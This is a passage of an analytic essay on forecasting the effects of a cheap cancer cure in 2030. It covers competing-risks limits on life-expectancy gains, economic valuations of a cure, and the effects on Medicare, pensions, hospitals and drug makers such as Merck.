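The age at which a disease kills can matter more than how many people it kills. Japanese doctors are allowed to record "old age" as a cause of death, and it accounts for more women's deaths than cancer does. Removing it would add less than half as many years of life as removing cancer, since those women would soon die of something else.

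The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Taiwan's interior ministry calculated a similar gain in life expectancy, 3.46 years, from data for 2023, when cancer caused about 26% of deaths. The gain shrinks as ordinary medicine improves. A forecast for 2030 based on Japan's 2021 figure, 3.43 years for men, therefore has to allow for progress that would have happened without the cure.

Cures also interact. Removing cancer, heart disease and stroke one at a time gives Japanese men life expectancy gains that sum to 5.07 years, but removing all three together gives 5.84. A man who escapes cancer may die of a heart attack two years later, so he gets the full benefit of the cancer cure only if heart disease is cured too. Adding up separate estimates for the cures on Amodei's list would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

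### What death records leave open

All these figures assume that the people saved by the cure would have the same risk of dying from other causes as everyone else of their age. Demographers call this assumption independence, and *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy*, a recent application of the method, states that the calculation requires it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 die of cancer in the first year and 8 of the remaining 80 die of other causes in the second, leaving 72 alive. The number who would have survived without cancer depends on how healthy the 20 were otherwise. If they were typical, a tenth of them would have died in the second year, like the others, and 90 of the 100 would have survived. The standard formula gives this answer. But if all 20 were so ill with other diseases that they would have died in the second year anyway, a cure would have delayed their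 deaths by a year, and only 72 people would have survived. If the 20 were unusually healthy apart from their cancer, as many as 92 could have survived.

The death records are identical in every case. They show what happened to the 80 people who were still alive in the second year, but not what would have happened to the 20 who had died. The records rule out any number below 72 or above 92, but they give no reason to prefer 90 to 72.

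Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that this is a general problem. Competing risks are causes of death that a person faces at the same time, so removing one leaves the person exposed to the others. A statistician who knows exactly how many people die of each cause at each age can always build a model with independent risks that reproduces those numbers. The model uses the observed death rate from each cause among people still alive and treats the rates as unconnected. Infinitely many models with connected risks reproduce the same numbers, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the risks are independent.

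Assuming that causes of death are independent can produce a large error. Tsiatis invented a population with two diseases, in which someone who would die early of one would probably have resisted the other for longer. In one version, 67% of the population would still be alive at age 4 (in arbitrary units of time) if the second disease disappeared. A statistician who assumed independence and otherwise made no mistakes would calculate 30%. Tsiatis chose the example for its simplicity and didn't claim that any real pair of diseases behaves this way.

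This limit is stricter than most in the argument from theory, because it doesn't depend on chaos or a shortage of computing power. A superintelligence that had only the death records could not choose between 72 and 90, however long it thought. It could choose if it had other evidence. For example, if hospital notes showed that most of the 20 also had failing hearts, the answer would be closer to 72. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the result no longer holds if there are data about individuals, such as whether they smoke. The proof still needs an assumption about how such traits affect risk, for example that smoking multiplies a person's risk by the same factor at every age.

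Greater intelligence might help a forecaster find that evidence and work out what it implies. Tsiatis concluded that a realistic answer needs a closer study of the biology. After 2030, doctors could also begin to collect the missing observations by following the people the cure saved and counting how many died of other causes. A forecaster who had to estimate that number in 2029 could revise the estimate within a few years.

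### Smoking, frailty and Alzheimer's disease

Existing evidence suggests that many cancer patients are not typical, and smoking is the clearest reason. Between 1900 and 1975, the gap between American women's and men's life expectancy grew from 2.0 to 7.8 years. Arias and colleagues attribute this to heart disease and lung cancer among men, both of which increased largely because men took up cigarettes early and in large numbers. A man cured of lung cancer is therefore more likely than other men his age to have a heart attack, so the standard formula credits him with too many extra years.

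Smoking also makes past declines in cancer a poor guide to the effects of a cure. In Spain, falling lung cancer mortality added 0.29 years to men's life expectancy between 1980 and 2024, while rising lung cancer mortality took 0.23 years from women's, according to *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates, Spain* (Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues, 2026). When people quit smoking, their risk of heart disease falls along with their risk of lung cancer, but a drug that only stopped cancer from killing them would not reduce their risk of heart disease.

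Some people are also more vulnerable than others their age to nearly every cause of death, a trait demographers call frailty. An 85-year-old with weak kidneys and poor lungs may die of a tumour that a fitter person would have survived. If frail people make up a large share of cancer deaths, the extra years will again be fewer than the formula implies. Today's cancer survivors provide some evidence about this, but the comparison is imperfect because some chemotherapy and radiotherapy damages the heart, which people who took the cure instead would avoid.

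By contrast, the people saved by a cure may develop Alzheimer's disease less often than others of their age. Long-term studies of older people have repeatedly found that people who have had cancer are less likely to develop Alzheimer's, and that people with Alzheimer's are less likely to be diagnosed with cancer. Part of this association may come from bias in the data, because cancer kills some people before they can develop dementia, and doctors may not look as hard for tumours in patients who already have it. There may also be a biological reason, since cancer cells survive and multiply when they should not, while Alzheimer's involves the death of cells that should survive. The people saved would have a lower risk if the association is real and the cure doesn't alter whatever causes it.

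Smoking and frailty probably matter more for the total gain in life expectancy, so the official estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, but they are unlikely to be far off. If the people saved gained a quarter fewer years than the formula assumes, each Japanese man saved would gain about 9 years instead of 12, and the gain in men's life expectancy would fall from 3.07 years to 2.3.

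### Projections for the United States

The US tables are older. According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, a newborn American had a 22% chance of eventually dying of cancer and a 31% chance of dying of heart disease at the death rates of that time.

*The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that without a cure, 30.7 million Americans would die of cancer between 2030 and 2064 and lose 380 million years of life. This is about 12.4 years per death, close to the figure for Japanese men. Multiplying it by the 22% chance of dying of cancer suggests that a cure would raise American life expectancy by about 2.7 years, though this calculation mixes data from different periods.

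Philipson and colleagues allow for differences between cancer patients and the general population. They start from United Nations projections of how long Americans of each age will live, then reduce them using the relative survival rates of patients with breast, bowel, prostate and lung cancer. But many of the deaths in those survival data are from the cancer itself, which the cure would prevent, and the United Nations projections also describe a population in which cancer still kills people. Both choices make the estimate of years gained per person too low for a world with a cure, while any other illnesses that the adjustment misses would make it too high.

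The projected number of cancer deaths adds more uncertainty than a moderate failure of independence would. The study applies 2023 cancer death rates to every year up to 2064, so deaths rise as the population grows and ages. If the rates instead kept falling by 2% a year, the pace Amodei cited, the total would be roughly 19 million rather than 30.7 million. The cure would then save far fewer people, because other treatments and better prevention would already have saved the rest. Choosing between these totals requires forecasting medical progress without the cure.

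Neither the American study nor the official tables show how many of the survivors would have heart disease or dementia in a particular year, but the tables do allow some rough calculations. The quarter of Japanese men who now die of cancer would eventually die of something else. If those deaths were divided among the other causes in their present proportions, heart disease would eventually kill about 18% of Japanese men instead of 14%. The share of men dying of heart disease would rise by about a third even if the risk for a man of any given age had not changed.

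These extra deaths would come later. In the United States, about 600,000 fewer people would die in the first year of the cure. Annual deaths would then climb again as the people it had saved died of other causes. If births stayed constant and there were no migration, the population would eventually be larger by the same percentage as the gain in life expectancy, about 3% for a gain of 2.7 years. Most of the additional people would be old, which matters for pensions and Medicare. In the Japanese tables, at least three-quarters of the years men gain and two-thirds of the years women gain come after age 65.

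The proportional increase is largest at the oldest ages. Suppose that cancer causes 25% of American deaths before 85 and 12% after that. These are round numbers for illustration, though the second is close to the Japanese figure for people who have reached 90. Applying the formula to the 2024 life table gives:

| Out of 100,000 born | With cancer deaths | Without cancer deaths | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
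| Reach 85 | 43,776 | about 53,800 | 23% |
| Reach 100 | 2,116 | about 3,700 | 77% |

Small reductions in risk accumulate over a long life, so the number of centenarians rises by three-quarters even though cancer causes few deaths at that age. But the table describes people who have no risk of dying of cancer at any age, and the first of them would turn 85 in 2115. Americans who turn 85 in 2035 would have had only five years of protection. With the same shares, 80% of those alive at 80 would reach 85, instead of 74%, so about 8% more people would turn 85 that year.

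More very old people would mean more dementia, because the risk rises steeply with age. The size of the increase depends on whether the inverse association between cancer and dementia is real. Suppose that at some point a million of the people saved are over 85, and that 30% of people that age have dementia. The survivors would add 300,000 patients if their risk is typical, or 200,000 if it is a third lower. In either case, a health ministry would need to build more nursing homes unless treatments for dementia improved.

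### When other death rates change too

A cause-deleted life table sets one death rate to zero and leaves the others unchanged. According to *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of ten Latin American countries, the results are therefore "a counterfactual exercise and not an epidemiological forecast". Other death rates have seldom stayed constant for long. In Spain, life expectancy rose by 9.0 years for men and 8.1 years for women between 1980 and 2024, and Llorca and colleagues found that lower cancer mortality accounted for only 0.62 years of the gain for men and 0.80 years for women. Most of the gain came from changes in death rates that a cancer model would have held constant.

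The cure could also change death rates from other causes. Some smokers might see less reason to quit once lung cancer could no longer kill them, and more of them would then die of heart and lung disease. Cardiologists might get money and staff that used to go to cancer care, which could prevent some heart attacks. The man with the blood disease might miss transfusions because the nearest ward is now two hours away, but the life table still uses his chance of dying from before the cure.

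## Economic estimates of what a cure is worth and costs

A cure that added 2.7 years to the average American life would also change what people earn, how much tax they pay and what they draw from public programmes. Economists' largest estimates of these effects run to hundreds of trillions of dollars. Most of that total represents the value people place on staying alive, not money that anyone would receive or that could fund pensions or cancer wards.

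### Pricing a year of life

Economists infer the value of a longer life from the choices people make about small risks. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) give the example of workers who want an extra $500 a year to take a job that raises their annual risk of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive an extra $5 million. That sum is the value of a statistical life. Few people would accept $5 million in return for certain death, so the figure applies only to small changes in risk.

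Spreading the $5 million over the years a worker has left gives the value of a statistical life-year. If the workers have 40 years left and every year counts equally, a year is worth $125,000. But economists usually discount the future, counting a distant year for less than next year, so each year must be worth more for the total to reach $5 million. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the same $5 million gives a value of about $234,000 a year.

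### The $197 trillion estimate

In an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that projects cancer deaths, Philipson and colleagues value each added year of life at $580,000. They take this to be the figure the American government uses to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, citing a 2023 review that is missing from their reference list. They value a year the same at any age, so if a woman who would have died of breast cancer at 45 instead lives to 75, the gain is 30 times $580,000, or $17.4 million.

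In the main scenario, cancer deaths fall in a straight line from 2030 and reach zero by 2040. This saves 339.1 million of the 380 million life-years that Americans would lose without a cure, and valuing each year saved at $580,000 gives the headline total of $197 trillion. Dividing that total by 380 million understates the value per life-year, at about $518,000, because the 380 million includes years that the gradual cure doesn't save. In the test case, where cancer deaths stop at once in 2030, the same method would give about $220 trillion.

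The result is proportional to the value of a life-year, so using other published values changes it a great deal. *The price of curing cancer* (Gandjour, 2021) gives $50,000 to $100,000 for a year in full health as the threshold commonly used in American academic studies. Murphy and Topel's own value peaks at a little over $350,000, in 2004 dollars.

| Value of a life-year | Deaths reach zero by 2040 | Deaths stop in 2030 |
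|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $34 trillion | $38 trillion |
| $350,000 | $119 trillion | $133 trillion |
| $580,000 | $197 trillion | $220 trillion |

Philipson and colleagues call their estimate robust because it stays large when they vary the speed and completeness of the cure. A cure would be worth $76 trillion if it halved cancer deaths over 25 years, $134 trillion if it cut them by 80% over 20 years, and $183 trillion if it eliminated them over 15 years. They don't vary the value of a life-year or the number of people who would die without a cure. If cancer death rates kept falling by 2% a year anyway, leaving about 19 million deaths to prevent, the $197 trillion estimate would fall to roughly $120 trillion.

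The estimate "over 35 years" includes years of life after the period ends, because the calculation credits all of a person's added years to the year in which cancer would have killed them. For example, it counts all the years gained by someone saved in 2064. The paper's average of $16,282 per American per year is therefore not what people would gain in a typical year before 2065.

The paper also treats the cure as an investment. It assumes that research would cost between $500 billion and $900 billion, spread over ten years from 2030, and calculates a return of 570% to 1,024% a year. The return is this high because deaths start to fall almost as soon as the spending begins. If the first benefits came ten years later, a $900 billion programme would return roughly 33% a year, which is still a very high return. Neither estimate includes the cost of treating patients once the cure exists.

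### One study under several names

News reports give a lower total and different authors. In March 2026, FOX 2 Detroit's *A cure for cancer would deliver $185T economic windfall, report says* covered a report from Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group. Unleash Prosperity's *Curing Cancer Would Produce A $185 TRILLION Economic Windfall* credits the work to economists Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson. The think tank ITIF gives $186 trillion and names the same two men, but cites the April working paper, which lists Philipson and three other authors but not Moore. Moore's own column in the Daily Herald attributes the calculation to Philipson and other economists at the University of Chicago.

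The three totals almost certainly come from versions of one analysis, so they are not evidence that independent researchers agree. They share the 30.7 million deaths, the period from 2030 to 2064 and the alternative scenario of an 80% reduction over 20 years. Most of the earlier figures, including the returns on investment, are about 6% lower than the later ones. Changing a single input would produce this difference, for example valuing a life-year at about $548,000 instead of $580,000.

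### Why an older estimate was $50 trillion

Murphy and Topel estimated in 2006 that a cure would be worth about $50 trillion to current and future Americans. That is about a quarter of the new figure of $197 trillion, mostly because the two studies express their results differently. The older estimate is in 2004 dollars, and consumer prices have since risen by roughly 70%, so it would be about $85 trillion today. It is also a present value, which discounts later benefits, while the new figure is an undiscounted sum.

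Philipson and colleagues also give a present value of $125 trillion, using an effective discount rate of about 2% a year after inflation. Murphy and Topel discounted the benefits to people not yet born at 3.5%. At 3.5%, Philipson and colleagues' estimate falls to about $90 trillion, close to Murphy and Topel's in today's money.

The estimates match partly by luck, because the remaining differences have opposite effects. In Murphy and Topel's model, the value of a life-year falls by more than half between the ages of 50 and 80 as health and spending decline, which lowers the value of curing a disease that mostly kills old people. But they also counted the benefits to all future generations, which raises their estimate, while Philipson and colleagues counted only deaths prevented by 2064.

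Both estimates leave out the benefit of not being ill. If a cheap drug spares someone an operation and months of chemotherapy but doesn't lengthen their life, both calculations put the benefit to that person at zero. Murphy and Topel thought that improvements in the quality of life between 1970 and 2000 might have been worth more than the added years.

### Why the value is neither GDP nor tax revenue

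Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. If the cure gives a retired woman of 75 another ten years, the method behind the $197 trillion estimate values them at $5.8 million. GDP rises only if someone produces more because she is alive, and the government collects only the taxes that she and those producers pay. Murphy and Topel point out that national accounts do not include the value of living longer, which is why they thought it worth estimating separately.

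Past medical innovations produced an estimated $155.3 trillion in health gains over 30 years, but only $10.8 trillion in productivity and $2.01 trillion in federal income tax, according to a study published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). If a cancer cure worth $197 trillion followed the same proportions, it would raise production by about $14 trillion and income tax revenue by about $2.5 trillion over 35 years. Both increases may be overestimates, since most of the years of life a cancer cure adds come after age 65.

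Coverage of the cure has often confused the two. Fox News reported that a cure would deliver $185 trillion "to the U.S. economy", and quoted Moore as saying that a substantial reduction in cancer deaths could probably add a percentage point to annual growth of about 3%. The April paper doesn't model growth. Its estimate of $16,282 per person per year equals about a fifth of average personal income, but it isn't money that households could spend.

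The value helps a government decide whether to pay for research, provided that the government also counts the costs. Murphy and Topel didn't deduct future treatment costs from their $50 trillion figure. For 1970 to 2000, they found that longer lives were worth $95 trillion and that the growth in medical spending cost about $35 trillion. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the extra years. This comparison understates the benefits, because some of the spending bought comfort or mobility rather than longer life, but it shows that costs can exceed benefits for a large group even when the country as a whole gains far more than it spends.

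### What happens to medical spending

A cure saves the cost of treating cancer but adds the cost of treating the illnesses people get later. The Future Elderly Model, a simulation by economists and doctors from the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, follows a sample of about 100,000 people on Medicare. For each year, it predicts their illnesses, the cost of their care and which of them die, then adds a new group of 65-year-olds.

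*Future Health and Medical Care Spending of the Elderly* (Goldman, Shang and colleagues, 2005) gives model-based estimates for people who have cancer at 65. Their care costs $1,787 more a year than that of similar people without cancer, in 2005 dollars, but they die 2.1 years sooner. Over the rest of their lives, their care costs only $15,709 more. The difference is small partly because many people who are free of cancer at 65 develop it later, and partly because the last year of life is expensive whatever the cause of death. Goldman and colleagues conclude that eliminating any one disease would not save Medicare money, but their figures better support their weaker claim that it would not save much.

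Bhattacharya, Shang and colleagues, in *Technological Advance in Cancer and the Future of Medical Care Expenditures*, used the same model to simulate an inexpensive cure directly, along with much better screening and a vaccine that prevents cancer. They found that no scenario held significant promise of securing Medicare's finances by 2030. According to Gandjour, they priced the cure at $10,000 a patient, which makes their simulation the closest to the test case.

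Gandjour's own calculation, for Germany, suggests that a cure would slightly increase spending. The savings on cancer care would almost cover the cost of longer lives, so the average person's remaining lifetime health costs, excluding the price of the drug, would rise by about €10,000, from €135,303 to €145,331. The American comparison of people with and without cancer at 65 found a difference in the opposite direction, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing, because Gandjour removes cancer at every age, including the added years. Both changes are modest compared with total spending.

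The price of the drug could easily outweigh all this. German insurers were paying about €101,000 for each year of life gained from new cancer drugs. At that rate, a complete cure would cost about €270,000 per insured person and would more than triple total health spending. The test case assumes a cheap drug, which removes one of the largest uncertainties about the cost. A real forecaster would have to predict what the patent owner would charge and what governments would agree to pay.

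Costs also depend on the health of the people who live longer. Goldman and colleagues simulated an anti-ageing compound that would raise health spending in 2030 by 14% if it extended healthy lives, but by 70% if it kept unhealthy people alive. A cancer cure would increase longevity much less, but its cost would also depend on how ill the people it saves would be from other causes, which is the unknown that Tsiatis identified.

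### Pensions, work and taxes

Spending on public pensions is easier to predict than medical bills, because people who live longer usually draw their pensions for longer. *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging* (Goldman, Cutler and colleagues, 2013) used a later version of the Future Elderly Model that starts at age 51 and includes work, pensions and Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer people. In one scenario, new cancer cases fell gradually by 25% between 2010 and 2030. The number of Americans over 65 in 2060 was only 0.8% higher than without the change, mainly because people who avoided cancer died of other causes.

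In another scenario, people aged more slowly, which delayed most fatal diseases at once and added 2.2 years to life expectancy at 51. The population over 65 grew by 6.9% and public spending rose greatly, especially on Social Security. Gradually raising the Medicare eligibility age from 65 to 68, and the normal retirement age for Social Security from 67 to 68, could offset the increase. Whether longer lives damage the budget therefore depends partly on how Congress responds, which the model can't predict. The model also assumes that the underlying patterns in people's behaviour stay the same, which is the assumption Lucas objected to.

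The study valued slower ageing at $7.1 trillion over fifty years, although it would add nearly as much life expectancy as the 2.7 years from a cancer cure. Some of the difference from the $197 trillion estimate for a cure arises because the benefits of slower ageing start slowly and later years are discounted, but estimates of what comparable gains are worth can evidently differ more than tenfold.

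Each saved person's effect on the federal budget depends heavily on when they retire. Suppose a worker pays $15,000 a year in federal taxes, a retired person receives $40,000 a year in pension and medical care, and a woman saved by the cure at 50 lives to 80. If she retires at 67, she pays $255,000 in taxes and receives $520,000, so the government loses $265,000. If she works until 72, she pays $330,000 and receives $320,000, so the government gains $10,000. A retired man saved at 75 costs the government $40,000 for each additional year he lives.

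Most of the added years come after 65, so a cancer cure alone would probably worsen Social Security's finances unless people worked longer or the rules changed. Amodei expects his wider package of advances to improve them. Forecasts of spending alone can't settle the matter. *The Fiscal Frontier* (2024), a study of how AI might change Social Security and Medicare, models the two programmes' spending but leaves payroll taxes and Medicaid to future research. Medicaid matters because it pays for much of the country's nursing-home care.

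The effect on the budget could also change direction over time. Savings on cancer treatment would begin in the first year, while pension costs would build up as the number of people saved grew, from about 600,000 after one year to perhaps 2.5 million after five. A budget office might correctly find that a cure improved the budget in 2031 and worsened it in 2045.

### Whether longer lives make people richer

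Cancer care takes up millions of hours of skilled work. In *Why Curing Cancer Will Boost Productivity* (2014), the economist Michael Mandel argues that a cure would raise output by freeing those workers to produce other things. By contrast, the Oxford economist Ian Goldin warns in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, October 2026) that AI may soon lengthen lives through better treatment of chronic disease and faster drug discovery, while progress against dementia lags far behind. A growing share of workers and public money would then go to caring for old people at the expense of more productive industries.

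Both writers could be right about different workers. A cancer surgeon is unlikely to become a care assistant in a nursing home, but a hospital nurse might. Neither writer estimates how many people would change jobs, so their arguments don't establish which effect is larger.

The main historical evidence comes from a dispute about the medical advances of the 1940s and 1950s, when antibiotics, insecticides and vaccination campaigns spread around the world. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reported in *Disease and Development* (2007) that life expectancy rose more in countries with more of the diseases these methods could control. A 1% rise in life expectancy increased population by about 1.7% to 2%. Total output grew by less, so income per person did not rise and may have fallen. They attributed this to more people sharing the same land and equipment.

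David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink objected in 2014 that the countries with the largest gains in life expectancy had also started with the worst health. Poor health in 1940 might have held back growth for decades, for example by stunting children who later joined the workforce. When they controlled for initial life expectancy, the apparent harm from longer lives disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson replied the same year that, using data going back to 1900, they still found no evidence that longer lives raised income per person. Initial life expectancy and the later gain are so closely related that the data can hardly separate their effects.

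Neither side's result applies easily to the test case. The campaigns of the 1940s saved many children in poor countries, who grew up to work and have children of their own. A cancer cure would mostly save older people in a rich country, and would eventually raise its population by about 3%. This would cause less crowding than the campaigns did, but fewer of the extra people would have jobs. If the population rose by 3% and output by 1%, GDP per person would fall by about 2%, even though the cure would have saved millions of people and everyone else might be no poorer.

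### Which directions hold up

| Effect of a cheap cure | Direction | What the direction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Value people place on their added years | Up in every estimate | Only the size is in dispute |
| Spending on public pensions | Up under present rules | Whether Congress raises the retirement age |
| Lifetime spending on health care | A small rise or a small fall | The price of the drug and the survivors' other illnesses |
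| Federal budget balance | Better or worse | How long people work, and which year the forecast covers |
| GDP per person | Higher or lower | How many survivors work, and where health workers go |

A forecaster can know roughly how much a cure would change medical spending without knowing whether spending would rise or fall. If a cheap cure would change lifetime medical costs by between a 10% fall and a 10% rise, a health ministry could plan for both, and a better estimate might not alter its decisions much. The effect on the budget balance is harder to forecast because its direction depends on laws that Congress has not yet passed and on when people who expected to die at 60 decide to retire. A superintelligence could calculate the balance for every plausible retirement age, but Congress might change that age in response to the calculations.

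## Accounts of who depends on cancer treatment

Most of the value of a cure would go to the people who live longer because of it. But every dollar Americans now spend on cancer is somebody's income. Financial records show a good deal about who receives that money, and therefore who would lose it if a cheap cure arrived in 2030.

### What cancer care costs

The U.S. National Cancer Institute estimated that cancer care cost the country $190.2 billion in 2015 and projected $208.9 billion for 2020. It compared the Medicare bills of people with cancer with those of similar people without it, so the totals cover only the extra spending that cancer causes. Because the bills date from 2007 to 2013 and the projection assumes a constant cost per patient, the totals miss most of the spending on the expensive immune therapies that reached the market later.

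Another official measure suggests a larger sum. The federal Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes 6.7% of health care spending in 2021 to neoplasms, which include benign tumours as well as cancers. Americans spent $4.5 trillion on personal health care in 2024, according to the American Medical Association. If neoplasms still accounted for 6.7% of that, they cost about $300 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP.

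About nine-tenths of the institute's total for 2020 pays for medical services such as hospital stays, operations and infusions, and the rest pays for drugs that patients take by mouth. Much of the money is spent on people who are dying. The American Cancer Society's press release *Cancer Care Costs High and Vary Substantially by Cancer Type and Stage* (2026; reprinted in full by Cancer Health, 2026) reports that cancer adds $121,746 to an older patient's medical bills in the last year of life, compared with $45,063 in the first year after diagnosis. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) projects 626,140 cancer deaths in 2026. If cancer adds as much to every dying patient's bills as it does to an older patient's, hospitals, doctors and drug makers receive about $76 billion for that last year of care. A cure would end that income, though treating the survivors' later illnesses would replace some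 of it.

### A company that depends on one cancer drug

The data company IQVIA put American spending on cancer drugs at $99 billion in 2023, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2024). It put spending on all medicines that year at $435 billion, according to wallstreet:online's *U.S. Medicines Spending Grew in 2023 as Greater Access Offset COVID-19-related Decline*. Cancer's share was about 23%, if both figures use the same prices. IQVIA expected cancer drug spending to reach nearly $180 billion by 2028, so the drug industry would probably have more to lose from a cure in 2030 than now. The industry's research also depends on cancer, which accounts for 38% of its research and development activity, according to Bayley, House and Lutzmayer (2026), in *Oncology Innovation*.

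Merck, one of the largest American drug companies, gets about half its revenue from Keytruda, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Merck's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the financial regulator, lists Keytruda sales of $31.7 billion in 2025, out of total sales of $65.0 billion. Merck's other cancer drugs bring the share to about 54%.

Merck expects to lose much of its Keytruda sales even without a cure. Cheaper copies of the drug could go on sale in the United States from December 2028, and the company expects a government-set price to apply from January 2029. A cure in 2030 would therefore eliminate less than the $31.7 billion in Keytruda sales that Merck reported for 2025.

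Merck has prepared for the expiry of Keytruda's patents by buying other firms, including Verona Pharma and Cidara Therapeutics. It told investors that its new products could bring in more than $70 billion a year by the mid-2030s, according to Fierce Pharma's *Merck, lining up post-Keytruda future, touts $70B+ in annual opportunities*. More than half of the products that Merck lists in late-stage trials are for cancer. They could replace Keytruda, but a cheap cure would make most of them worthless too.

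A forecaster who added up only the sales Merck lists under "Oncology" would miss some of what the company could lose from a cancer cure. In 2025, Merck sold $5.2 billion of Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. If cervical cancer stopped killing people, some parents might not bother to get their children the vaccine, although it also prevents genital warts.

Merck warns investors that "new, more effective treatments" from competitors could hurt its sales. It therefore foresees the kind of effect and its direction, but not its size or date. By contrast, it can name the month its main Keytruda patent expires. It also tells investors that it may face risks it doesn't yet know about.

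### How cancer income supports other patients

Hospitals earn money from cancer through operations, infusions, radiotherapy, scans and long stays. No official national total appears to exist for infusion and radiotherapy alone, but drug costs are better documented. Hospitals outside the federal system spent $7.3 billion on targeted cancer drugs in 2024, more than twice as much as on any other class of drug, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals generally charge insurers more for an infused drug than they paid for it, so expensive drugs can also be a large source of income.

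The margin is wider for hospitals in 340B, a federal programme created in 1992. It requires drug makers to discount outpatient drugs for hospitals that treat many poor patients and for some rural hospitals. Insurers often still pay about the usual price, and the hospital keeps the difference. For example, a hospital might buy a $10,000 infusion for $7,000, charge the insurer $10,000, and spend the $3,000 on a transfusion service that loses money. If a $100 pill replaced the infusion, the same percentage discount would leave the hospital only $30, even if it dispensed the pill itself.

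This dependence seems to be growing. In *Site-of-Care Shift for Physician-Administered Drug Therapies*, Blalock and Launsbach (2026) found that outpatient departments of 340B hospitals give a rising share of the drugs that Medicare covers when a clinic or hospital administers them. Both work for BRG, a private consultancy, but Merck also reports that the 340B programme's expansion reduced its sales in 2025.

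An invented hospital illustrates how losing cancer income affects the rest of a hospital. It takes in 1,000 a year, including 150 from cancer care, and spends 970, leaving a surplus of 30. Without cancer care, it could eventually avoid costs of 110, mostly for drugs and specialist staff. The other 40 had helped pay for heating, the emergency department and the billing office, which the hospital would still have to fund. In the first year it might avoid only 60, because of leases and employment contracts.

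| | With cancer care | First year without it | Later years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 850 | 850 |
| Costs | 970 | 910 | 860 |
| Result | surplus of 30 | deficit of 60 | deficit of 10 |

Patients who never had cancer now depend on a hospital that loses money. Its managers might not have foreseen this from their departmental accounts. If they charged the cancer department 45 for its share of the heating and other common costs, the department would appear to lose 5 a year, even though the hospital would be 40 worse off without it.

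A small error in the figures could also reverse the forecast. The hospital would break even if it could avoid 120 in costs instead of 110, and would have a small surplus if it could avoid 125. It might also replace some of the lost income by treating more heart patients. To restore its old surplus, it would need new work that brought in 40 more than it cost.

### A pill or a cell therapy

The county hospital loses its infusion income because the cure is a pill that people take at home. Even if the pill cost as much as the infusions, much of the money would move from hospitals to pharmacies. Smaller changes in the form of treatment already affect what hospitals do. For example, Merck now sells a version of Keytruda that a nurse can inject under the skin instead of giving it by drip.

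A cure made separately for each patient would have very different effects. In CAR-T therapy, which doctors already use against some blood cancers, a laboratory alters the patient's immune cells to attack the cancer, and a hospital returns them to the blood. AJMC reported on 778 of these treatments at 39 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. Patients stayed in hospital for about 17 days on average, including 7 in intensive care.

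If a universal cure needed stays as long as that, treating only the 626,140 people who would otherwise die each year would fill about 29,000 hospital beds every day, some 12,000 of them in intensive care. Treating all 2.1 million people newly diagnosed each year would fill about 98,000 beds. These numbers are rough, because hospitals have had years since then to shorten these stays, but such a cure seems unlikely to be cheap.

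Hospitals as a whole might then need more specialist staff and earn more from cancer than they do now. The county hospital could still lose its ward, because small hospitals rarely have the equipment or intensive care beds for this kind of treatment. Its patients would travel to a large centre, perhaps the one where the man with the blood disease now has to drive. The form of the cure could therefore change whether hospitals as a whole gain or lose income without changing what happens in his town.

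The speed of the change also depends on how quickly people get the treatment. For medicines launched in the United States between 2020 and 2024, patients filled only 35% of prescriptions in the first year (Prichett 2026, *U.S. Medicine Use Climbs Amid Continued Affordability and Access Challenges*). Insurers rejected most of the rest. The test case rules out such delays, but with a real cure, hospitals might lose the income over several years and have more time to adjust.

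### Earlier patients and future screening

A cure would not undo the harm that earlier treatments had done. Some people would still have hearts damaged by chemotherapy, arms swollen after the removal of lymph nodes, or a stoma bag after bowel surgery. Between the first year after diagnosis and the last year of life, cancer adds an average of $7,141 a year to an older patient's medical bills, according to Cancer Health. Some of that money pays for scans and drugs to catch or prevent a recurrence, which the cure could make unnecessary. Care for lasting damage would continue for decades, while fewer young doctors would train in oncology, the specialty with the most expertise in that damage.

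The future of screening is harder to predict. Finding cancer early currently saves lives and money. First-year medical costs for bowel cancer are about $49,000 at an early stage and $116,000 at an advanced one. If a cheap pill worked equally well at every stage, doctors would have much less reason to look for tumours in people who felt healthy. But a tumour can block the bowel or press on the spine before anyone notices it, so some screening might still be worthwhile. Screening could even increase, because doctors would worry less about harshly treating small tumours that would never have hurt the patient.

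A breast cancer surgeon argues in Respectful Insolence's *Bloviations and pontifications on the state of cancer research, part 1* that surgeons would still have plenty to do after a cure, because most of his operations are biopsies and doctors would need to find out who has cancer. He may be right if the cure has side effects or is expensive. But if it were as safe and cheap as the test case assumes, doctors might give it to anyone with a suspicious lump and skip the biopsy.

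### Would a cure wreck the economy?

The surgeon was replying to L. Vincent Poupard, who had claimed in "Why There Will Never Be a Cure for Cancer" that a cure would devastate the American economy. The medical blog KevinMD shared the article as an "interesting take". Poupard wrote that one American in a thousand worked in a field linked to cancer research. He predicted that a cure would cause mass unemployment, more homelessness around research centres, and higher taxes to support the people who lost their jobs.

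He gave no source for the number of workers, and there seems to be no good official count of everyone who works on cancer. Federal statistics count radiation therapists separately but group nurses who give chemotherapy with all other nurses. If cancer's share of health workers matched its share of health spending, about one health worker in 15 would depend on it. The true share is probably lower, since so much of the money goes to drugs.

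The surgeon first replies that Poupard exaggerated the sums. In about 2007, the National Cancer Institute's budget was around $5 billion. Charities and drug companies brought total spending on cancer research to roughly $10 billion, in an economy of more than $13 trillion. The reply answers Poupard's claim about research, but not the stronger claim he could have made about treatment, which costs perhaps 30 times as much as research.

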